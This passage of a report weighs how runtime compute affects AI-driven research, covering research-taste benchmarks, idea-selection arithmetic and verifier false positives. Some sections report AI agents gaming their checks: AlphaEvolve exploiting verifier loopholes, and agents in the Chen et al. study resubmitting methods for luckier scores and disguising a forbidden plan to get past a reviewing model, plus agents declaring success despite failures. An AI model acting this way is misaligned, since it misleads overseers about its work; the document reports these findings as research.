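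Ord raises a similar concern about METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If agents' costs grow faster than the length of the tasks they complete, part of the growth in time horizons comes from higher spending. The expenditure horizon avoids this problem because it fixes the budget for both humans and agents.

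### What OpenAI discloses about its own research

Companies have begun to report how much runtime compute their researchers use, and it is growing fast. In July 2026, OpenAI said that over six months the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold and its internal token use by agents had grown about 22-fold. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in its research department generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

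These figures measure different things, and the 100-fold increase is hard to interpret without knowing the starting share. A share can't exceed 100%, so coding inference must have started at 1% of research compute or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect the rest of the research budget, or from 0.2% to 20%, which would mean a large shift away from experiments and training. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress on their own.

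OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for human work, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the heaviest users were spending several times a junior researcher's pay. But OpenAI values these tokens at the prices it charges customers, which may be well above its own costs.

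OpenAI also reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so an agent that spends the day repeating a failed experiment adds as much to this figure as one that finds a better training method. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although the company's supply of compute had grown considerably since 2025.

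A newer model may have caused much of the increase in spending. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that daily spending per researcher was fairly steady at around $150 to $165 into July and then rose steeply to about $600. His best guess is that OpenAI's staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model led researchers to choose a larger budget, so comparing OpenAI's research before and after July would again mix the effect of the model with the effect of the budget.

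OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks. However, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and whose outcome the classifier could determine.

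The intervention rate shows that long tasks still took up some of the researchers' attention, but not whether more runtime compute would have made that unnecessary. To find out, OpenAI would have to give agents the same tasks with different budgets and compare how often a person had to step in. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how their research spending divides between people, data, experiments and inference. Those figures would show the size of the runtime budget, but measuring its value would still require results at different budgets.

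OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' work gives some indication of where the extra compute goes. The agents generated more tokens in every category of research work between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of their output, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

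## Does longer reasoning improve research judgment, or only work that can be checked?

People probably still choose which ideas to pursue at other AI companies besides OpenAI. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment of four frontier AI companies, none of which appeared to let agents decide what to research or how to spend the budget. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste" as an example of why human labour could remain a bottleneck. If agents can't take over these choices, each further unit of runtime compute adds less to research.

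*Research judgment*, also called research taste, is the skill of making such choices before anyone knows the answer. It has at least four parts that researchers can test separately. The table uses the example of a team that wants to train a small language model more cheaply.

| Part of judgment | A decision the team faces | How to score the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Whether to work on the training data or the training algorithm | Fund both projects and compare them months later |
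| Predicting results | Which of two training settings will work better | Run both |
| Reading results | Whether a 0.3% improvement is real | Repeat the run many times |
| Knowing when to stop | Whether to abandon a run that looks poor after an hour | Let it finish anyway |

Choosing a question is the slowest and most expensive of these to score, and there is less good evidence about it than about the others.

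### Why practice on checkable problems might carry over

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems strengthens habits that are also useful in research, such as testing a step or dropping a bad approach. Many AI experiments produce a numerical result, so a developer could reward a model for predicting that result, much as for solving an equation. At runtime, a model that thinks for longer can compare more possible experiments and look for more ways a result might be misleading.

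But a model that practises on problems its developer has chosen gets no practice at choosing problems itself. Some judgments also depend on facts that nobody can work out by thinking. Suppose a change seems to make a program 0.3% faster, but repeated runs typically vary by 0.5%. The team would need about 22 runs of each version to be fairly confident that a gain of that size wasn't chance. Longer thinking might lead an agent to ask for those runs, but it can't replace them. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar possibility for AI research as a whole, that AI systems could become very good at certain kinds of optimisation without improving at every kind of algorithmic discovery.

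### Early evidence on where reasoning helps

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) combined results from over 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets to compare answers given after a chain of reasoning with answers given directly. Reasoning helped a lot in mathematics and formal logic but much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, nearly all the benefit came from items with an equals sign in the question or the answer.

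This compared some reasoning with none, not larger budgets with smaller ones, and the models had not gone through the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o1. Ord's analysis showed that later reasoning models did gain from longer chains of reasoning on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. However, many of those questions involve calculation, and all have definite answers, so these gains are weak evidence about research judgment.

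Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned longer. One task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With little reasoning, models sensibly relied mainly on hours of study. With more, some gave extra weight to sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Giving the models a few solved examples largely corrected the mistake. An agent that thinks for a long time about a weak pattern in its results could likewise give that pattern too much weight.

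Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out such failures, so the results don't show how common they are. The tests of later models on AI research decisions mostly found small or moderate gains from extra thinking.

### Designing experiments with four amounts of thinking

The most direct test is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which consists of eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate agent, which always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The model then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. Its own thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. Because the same agent does the programming for every model, differences in score should mostly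 reflect how well each model designs experiments and interprets their results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Their main score is a *compute multiplier*, which measures how efficiently a model uses experiment compute compared with the expert. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. They ran Claude Opus 5 with four amounts of thinking:

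| Thinking by Claude Opus 5 | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 | 0.27 |
| Medium effort | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 | 0.35 |
| Maximum effort | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.25 |
| Maximum effort with enforced thinking | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 | 3.40 |

Enforced thinking required the model to keep working after it started an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished.

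The estimated multiplier rises at every step, which suggests that extra thinking improves experiment design. The intervals are wide because there are only a few tasks and a model's results differ greatly between them. The last step is especially uncertain. In a direct comparison on six of the tasks, enforced thinking made Opus 5 about 1.38 times as efficient as maximum effort alone, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Enforced thinking also raised total cost by 53%.

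A better model made a bigger difference than more thinking. Claude Opus 4.5, with a thinking budget of 24,000 tokens, had a multiplier of 0.12. Opus 5 was almost five times as efficient even at low effort, and going from low to maximum effort made it a further 2.2 times as efficient. Extra thinking could still make up for a small gap between models. With enforced thinking, Opus 5 did about as well as its successor, Opus 5.5, which had a multiplier of 2.30 at maximum effort, but Opus 5 cost 42% more to run.

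A company could afford far more reasoning than this. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per run, including chips, while the human experts cost $9,123. Nobody knows how much further the multiplier would rise if the difference were spent on longer reasoning.

With enforced thinking, Opus 5 often wrote down the result it expected before an experiment ran and listed conditions for stopping early. But it also searched the research literature much more widely, so some of the gain may also have come from information it looked up.

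All these tasks have a clear score, which the model can check after each experiment. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the score and not telling the model how they would calculate it. Opus 5's multiplier at maximum effort fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the human experts could see their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't vary the amount of thinking in this version, so it's unclear whether longer thinking helps as much when an agent has to work out for itself what counts as progress.

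Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes another project in which a clear score may have helped. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The gap to close was between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

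The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic reports only one budget, so the project doesn't show how much the agents' judgment depended on the size of the budget.

### Predicting what an experiment will show

An agent that can predict results can save its compute for experiments whose outcome is uncertain. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They described pairs of research ideas to models and asked which would work better on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even when they could consult related papers. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length, but that was evidently not enough for this task. The result doesn't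 show how a larger or smaller thinking budget would have affected accuracy.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how much thinking Claude Opus 5 did when predicting how much each of 160 changes would improve a small language model. They compared the predicted ranking with the real one using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one.

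| What Opus 5 had to work with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Lowest effort, no records of past experiments | 0.609 |
| Highest effort, no records | 0.648 |
| Lowest effort, with records | 0.892 |

More thinking improved the predictions slightly, while the results of 320 earlier experiments on the same model improved them greatly. Records of earlier experiments also helped all 13 models Wang and colleagues tested, and the worst model with records did better than the best one without them. This comparison covers only one research setting, but it fits Gema and colleagues' finding that a few examples could correct a mistake that longer reasoning had made worse.

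These records took a lot of compute to produce. Running 320 experiments would take about 5,700 hours on an H100 chip, based on the average for this setting. A company that has already run the experiments can reuse the results with little extra compute, but a new research direction may have few relevant records. Records from other language-model training projects also helped, raising the average correlation across five settings from 0.63 to 0.73.

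General knowledge is sometimes a better guide than past results. One of the changes involved Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's parameters. Similar changes had mostly helped in other projects, so a simple statistical method predicted an improvement of 0.018 on the error measure. But this project already used Muon, and the change made the result 0.036 worse. Opus 5, without seeing any records, had predicted that it would be 0.035 worse.

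Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar test on 1,173 experiments from their own study, and gave the models the earlier results from the same run. The simplest prediction is that the next score will equal the last one. The models' error is about halfway between the error of that prediction and the lowest error that random variation allows. The models' predictions have improved slowly since GPT-4 Turbo. The test compared models at fixed thinking settings, so it can't separate the effect of longer thinking from the effect of a better model.

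### Reading results and deciding what to do next

Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own staff at 129 moments from real working sessions between January and March 2026. In each, a researcher investigating an open-ended problem had taken a detour. Anthropic showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step suggested by Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time, and the one suggested by Opus 4.5, the best in November 2025, 51% of the time.

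Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone off course, so the results don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the company's staff. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out. With 129 moments, each percentage also has a margin of error of about eight points.

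Anthropic doesn't report results for the same model with different amounts of thinking, so we can't tell whether longer thinking contributed to the rise from 51% to 64%.

In TasteVal, models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, even at maximum effort, so a large thinking budget was not enough to make it take this basic precaution.

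More thinking may have led Opus 5 to stop more experiments early. It cancelled 0.27 experiments per run at low effort and 3.40 with enforced thinking, compared with 5.38 for the human experts. But enforced thinking kept the model active while experiments ran, which gave it more chances to look at early results. The number of cancellations also doesn't show whether it stopped the right experiments. Fable 5.1, for example, usually cancelled because of a programming error and rarely because an idea looked unpromising.

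### Choosing a question

Si, Yang and Hashimoto carried out the best-known studies of research ideas written by AI. In the first, according to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on seven machine learning topics and compared these with proposals by human researchers. Reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the AI-written ideas more novel. Claude was less convincing at evaluating proposals. In a follow-up study, researchers carried out ideas from both groups, and according to Kanke, the AI-written ideas lost their advantage.

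A proposal can therefore impress experts and still lead to disappointing results, so expert ratings alone are weak evidence of research judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also predates reasoning models, and the comparison was between AI and people, not between thinking budgets.

Newer models still have trouble judging proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise unsound methods in 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Kanke reports that the models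 were strongly biased towards approval. Neither result shows whether longer thinking would help.

Kanke's own study checked agents' choices by running the experiments they proposed. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each. They predicted whether each experiment would reach a threshold they had set, and ranked each paper's five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank.

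A panel of three models, two of which had also proposed experiments, judged 194 of the 415 to be sound, valuable and new. Seventy-three of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. Only about 5% of all completed experiments opened a new direction, while most extended the paper or checked its claims.

The agents were less good at choosing among their own proposals. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first was the one they valued most about as often, so the agent's ranking may have added nothing. All the judges were models and no humans took part, so the study doesn't show how well a good researcher would have chosen.

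Kanke ran every model at maximum effort, but the study did vary runtime spending in two other ways:

- The agents had read the paper's code and searched the literature before they made their predictions. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, predicted the results about as accurately.
- Some proposals came from a single agent and others from a team of copies that drafted ideas, criticised them and combined the best. Teams averaged 0.71 more good proposals out of five, but the interval runs from −0.10 to 1.52. They raised the average cost from $15.31 to $23.93, including the cost of running the experiments.

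Extra reading and discussion therefore brought no clear benefit, although this isn't the same as giving one agent more time to think. The rankings also had no consequences, since the agents knew that every experiment would run. They might have thought harder if the rankings had determined how their budget was spent.

Jaffe and Sherburn searched 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas and found only components that already existed in the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no original components either, so the tasks may not have required original ideas.

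### When agents run a whole project

In a complete project, an agent needs all four parts of judgment, and a bad early choice can waste all the work that follows. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports two *shadow evaluations*, tests whose graders had already worked on the same question.

Each run left more than half of its tokens unused, so a shortage of runtime compute doesn't explain why those graders rejected both agents' papers. The agents might have produced better work if a program had forced them to continue, but the two cases can't show this, because testing it requires repeating the same project with different token budgets.

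In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a chain of six AI agents. Three failed while the agents were running or evaluating experiments. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science, a conference for work with AI systems as lead authors. Among other recurring problems, the agents declared success despite obvious failures and showed weak scientific taste when designing experiments. The four attempts pursued different ideas and the study didn't compare runtime budgets, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning would have prevented these mistakes.

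Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research considerably even if Claude never develops good taste. In its view, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and people could set the direction while Claude does the rest. But Anthropic also says that its employees now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, which makes it more important to choose well among them.

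### An experiment that would isolate the effect of thinking

Newer models make better research decisions on several of these tests, but they also have different training and know about more recent research, so the results don't show that longer thinking caused the improvement. Only two teams (Jaffe and Sherburn; Wang and colleagues) gave the same model different amounts of thinking and scored its research decisions by real outcomes. TasteVal gives the model its question, and the prediction study gives it a list of changes to rank, so neither tests how well a model chooses a research question.

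A fuller experiment would have five steps:

1. Researchers pause real projects at points where someone has to make a decision, and save everything known at that moment.
2. They ask one model to decide with several budgets, such as 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens. The model gets the same information each time and can't look anything up.
3. They carry out every option, including the ones the model rejects, and repeat the runs enough times to rule out chance.
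4. They score each decision with a measure of success that they chose in advance.
5. They repeat the test with access to past experiments, to see whether thinking is worth more when the model has better evidence.

The experiment would need many decisions. Suppose a model picks the better of two options 60% of the time with a small budget and 65% with a large one. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,500 decisions per budget if each budget is tested on different decisions. If the model faces the same decisions at both budgets and mostly gives the same answers, several hundred may be enough.

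Much of the data needed for predicting results already exists. Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 completed experiments, which took an average of 65 chip-hours each. Researchers could pair these up without running new ones, but they would have to make sure the model hadn't seen the results in training.

Testing how well a model chooses research questions would be much harder, because testing each choice requires running two whole projects, and the results could take months. A company that funded 20 such pairs could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as the model picking the better project about 90% of the time instead of 50%.

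## How far does the cost of checking limit generating many research ideas and keeping the best?

A company that can't tell in advance which research idea is best can have its models propose many, judge them all, and keep the one that looks best. Cheaper inference lowers the price of each proposal. The benefit depends on how accurately the company can judge the proposals and on the cost of experiments, which need chips even when tokens are cheap.

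### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose the quality of a model's ideas follows a normal distribution, so that most ideas are close to average and very good ones are rare. A judge, which could be a person, another model or a small experiment, gives each idea a score, and the company keeps the idea with the highest score. Let *r* be the correlation between the scores and true quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that scores at random. If the scores are also normally distributed, the chosen idea is on average this many standard deviations better than the mean:

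*r* × *m*(*N*)

Here *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The winning idea's score is on average *m*(*N*) standard deviations above the mean score, but only a fraction *r* of that gap reflects real quality, and the rest is judging error.

| Accuracy of the judge (*r*) | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
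|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Choosing from 10 ideas with a judge whose accuracy is 0.6 works nearly as well as choosing from 1,000 ideas with a judge whose accuracy is 0.3. In both cases, the chosen idea is better than a little over 80% of the ideas the model produces. Doubling the judge's accuracy therefore helps almost as much as generating 100 times as many ideas.

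A judge with an *r* of 0.3 picks the better of two random ideas about 60% of the time, and one with an *r* of 0.6 does so about 70% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with researchers 60% of the time in *TASTE*, which would put its *r* at about 0.3 if the researchers were always right. Judging is easier on narrower questions. In Wang and colleagues' prediction test, Claude Opus 5's rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 with more thinking, and from 0.61 to 0.89 with records of past experiments. If these figures are treated as *r* and the company has 100 ideas, the extra thinking improves its pick about as much as 60 more ideas would, and the records improve it about as much as 4,900 more would.

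The formula assumes that the ideas are independent, but ideas from one model often resemble each other. If the qualities of any two ideas have a correlation of 0.5, the best idea's expected lead shrinks by a factor of √0.5 (about 0.71). With a perfect judge, the best of 1,000 such ideas has an expected lead of 2.3 standard deviations, less than the 2.5 for the best of 100 independent ideas.

### What testing costs

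Suppose a model generates ideas for $1 each, and an experiment that reveals an idea's true quality costs $1,000. Generating and testing 100 ideas costs $100,100, and the best is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the saving is $90, which is less than 0.1% of the total and less than a tenth of the cost of another test.

Cheap screening changes this considerably. Suppose the company generates 1,000 ideas, spends another $1 on each to have a model score it, and tests only the ten highest-scoring ideas. The total cost is now $12,000. The next table gives the approximate quality of the best idea after the ten tests.

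| Accuracy of the screen (*r*) | Best idea after ten tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 |

With a moderately accurate screen, the company gets a better idea than it did by testing 100, at less than an eighth of the cost. Inference is also a larger share of the cost, so making it ten times cheaper saves 15%. If the company keeps the budget at $12,000 and screens 10,000 ideas instead, the best idea improves from about 2.7 to 3.0, assuming an *r* of 0.5.

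The company still needs the tests because the screen is too inaccurate to find the best idea without them. With the original prices and the same $12,000, it could screen 5,000 ideas and test only two, but the best would be only about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

Small pilot experiments can also screen ideas. In *AI Research Preference Models*, an agent with five minutes to run pilots picked the better candidate 78.5% of the time, which corresponds to an *r* of nearly 0.8 if the pairs were drawn at random. But pilots use chips as well as tokens, so cheaper tokens lower only part of their cost.

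### When wrong answers pass the check

In this arithmetic, extra ideas never make the result worse. They can in practice, because some checks accept wrong answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the simplest case, in which a model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Their tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough ones to check whether passing programs were correct. A program that passes the original tests but fails the thorough ones is a *false positive*.

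Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability *p*, and a wrong attempt passes the verifier with probability *f*. If every correct attempt also passes, the share of passing answers that are correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If a weak model is right 5% of the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass the check, only 51% of its passing answers are correct, however many attempts it makes. A stronger model that is right 60% of the time does better with a single unchecked attempt.

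Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Weaker models produced false positives at a higher rate, and several could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with an unlimited budget. On these tasks, no amount of runtime compute could have replaced the training those models lacked.

More attempts can also raise the share of tasks that end in a false positive. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, half are hard, with a 1% chance, and 5% of wrong answers pass the check. With one attempt per task, about 46% of tasks get a correct answer and 3% get a false positive. With up to 50 attempts, stopping at the first answer that passes, 58% get a correct answer and 40% get a false positive. The model usually solves the easy tasks on the first attempt, so most later attempts go to hard tasks, where a passing answer is usually wrong.

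If a false positive does harm, it can be best to stop generating attempts early even when compute is free. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a false positive does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they examined. The best number varied a lot with the assumed harm, and for some models false positives rose only gradually. The experiments used simple tasks, models from 2024 and earlier, and tests written by people. A research company might do better with more thorough tests, or worse if it relied on tests written by the same model that produced the answers.

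Some errors in a verifier are so rare that only a large search is likely to find them. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 exploits a fault in the scoring program and gets the top score without being any good. The chance of at least one such exploit is 1% in ten attempts, 63% in 1,000, and nearly 100% in 10,000. With enough attempts, a company that keeps the one with the highest score will usually keep an exploit. Snell and colleagues probably had the same problem with their reward model in their larger searches.

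Proof checkers such as Lean are an exception. A company using one can search for as long as it likes without collecting false positives, provided it has stated the theorem correctly.

### Research with a measurable target

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for improving algorithms, is an example of large-scale search in which a program does the checking (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). A user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluation function runs and scores each new version, and the more promising versions go into the prompts for later proposals.

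On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside its scope.

AlphaEvolve uses a form of low-compute screening. It first runs each new program on a small scale to filter out faulty ones, then gives harder tests only to programs that do well enough on the easier ones.

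Better models also made it practical to use more compute on each check. FunSearch, an earlier system, used millions of proposals and needed checks that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, so it can use around 100 compute-hours to check each one. At that rate, 1,000 proposals take 100,000 compute-hours, and a million would take 100 million.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and compared a strong model with one whose output tokens cost about a thirtieth as much. On one fairly simple problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but running it many times was the least expensive way to beat the published result, at a few dollars in model fees. On a harder problem, the cheaper model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

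Every model call requires another evaluation, so a cheap model's advantage over a strong one depends on what an evaluation costs. Suppose a call costs 30 cents with the strong model and 1 cent with the cheap one, and the strong model needs 100 calls while the cheap one needs 200. At 1 cent per evaluation, the strong model's run costs $31 and the cheap model's costs $4. At $1 per evaluation, the runs cost $130 and $202 respectively. When evaluations are expensive, spending more on each idea and testing fewer of them saves money.

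Cheap models can still add useful variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models produced different approaches. AlphaEvolve similarly uses a fast model for breadth and a stronger one for depth (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in its verifiers instead of solving the problem. For example, if a verifier has to check that a function is positive everywhere but tests it only at a finite set of points, a search can find a function that is negative between those points.

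Designing a good verifier can take experts hours or months. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. This work is part of the cost of checking, even if each evaluation afterwards takes only seconds.

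AI systems can also do some of the checking. For one problem about sets of points in finite geometries, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, the reasoning system Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, so that a computer could check it instead of a person going through it line by line. But Deep Think's proof for the four-dimensional version was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

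### Automated researchers with benchmarks to improve

AI research rarely allows such exact checks, but some of it has a measurable target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and received a combined score from three to five benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

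The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of these behaviours from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the human researchers had to submit their ideas untested.

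The agents' inference cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. If the chip costs $3 an hour and is always busy, an agent and its experiments together cost $7 an hour. Making inference ten times cheaper would roughly halve this, to $3.40, whereas the same change saved less than 0.1% in the example with $1,000 tests.

The agents' winning scores are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of roughly 150, and chance variation in the benchmarks affects which method ranks first. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations of that variation above the true value. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the winning methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten behaviours, so the improvements were not just luck.

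Using several benchmarks was important because when the agents tried to improve their score on only one, the result didn't carry over to others. A single score was evidently too easy to raise without changing the behaviour it was meant to measure.

Some agents also tried to exploit the scoring. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the model that reviewed their code. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

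The agents' ideas were also far from independent. For flattery, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach, and for power-seeking, 95% did. Yet scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly, because the agents were refining what had already worked. The formula for choosing among independent ideas doesn't account for this refinement, so it understates what a search with good feedback can achieve.

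The approach depends on fast tests. Testing 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours. If a bad behaviour appeared only after a model had worked on its own for five days, testing each method once would take 18,000 hours, or 150 days with five tests running at a time. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to be similarly slow to test, and worry that safety research could then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

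### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

New model architectures are harder to check because the results of a small experiment may not hold for a large model. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined how common such improvements are in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without several innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most of the changes saved about the same proportion at every scale, and together they raised training efficiency less than tenfold. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers saved a larger proportion as scale increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of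 a large training run in 2023, they estimate that an early form of the Transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this change and to a better balance between model size and training data, whose value also depends on scale. These figures are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several factors of ten. A small error in the estimate of how quickly the LSTM improves with scale would change the figure of 352 considerably.

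If the estimates are roughly right, small experiments can identify ordinary improvements but are poor at identifying the most valuable ones. Suppose one idea makes training 1.5 times as efficient at every scale. Another makes training only 0.8 times as efficient in a tiny experiment, but its multiplier grows by half with each tenfold increase in compute. After six such increases, it makes training about nine times as efficient. A company that tests every idea in the tiny experiment keeps the first and discards the second. Generating a thousand more ideas wouldn't help, because the same test would reject any that resembled the second.

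Gundlach and colleagues recommend looking at how an improvement changes with scale. In this example, the company could test the second idea at three sizes, each ten times larger than the last. The multipliers would be 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8, which is a clear upward trend. Real measurements are noisier, and the trend might not continue. The three tests together would use about 0.01% of the compute of a full-sized run, but 111 times as much as the smallest test alone. With the same compute, the company could therefore test far fewer ideas this way than at one small size, so choosing which ideas to test would matter more.

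### Thinking and testing on the same chips

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divert compute from other uses to run an automated researcher. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from early 2025, argues that this compute would come partly from experiments. AI companies already have more ideas than they can test, so their progress is limited by compute for experiments. If an automated researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, running it only takes chips away from experiments on equally good ideas, so the essay concludes that "it makes sense to run zero copies" in this case.

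The essay cites a guess by Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, that the company's Gemini programme would progress about five times as fast with ten times the compute. If progress follows a power law, this implies an exponent of about 0.7. The table shows how much better an automated researcher's ideas have to be, given that exponent and assuming that progress is also proportional to the quality of the ideas.

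| Experiment compute diverted to thinking | Progress if ideas are no better | Improvement in ideas needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 93% | 8% |
| 30% | 78% | 28% |
| 50% | 62% | 62% |

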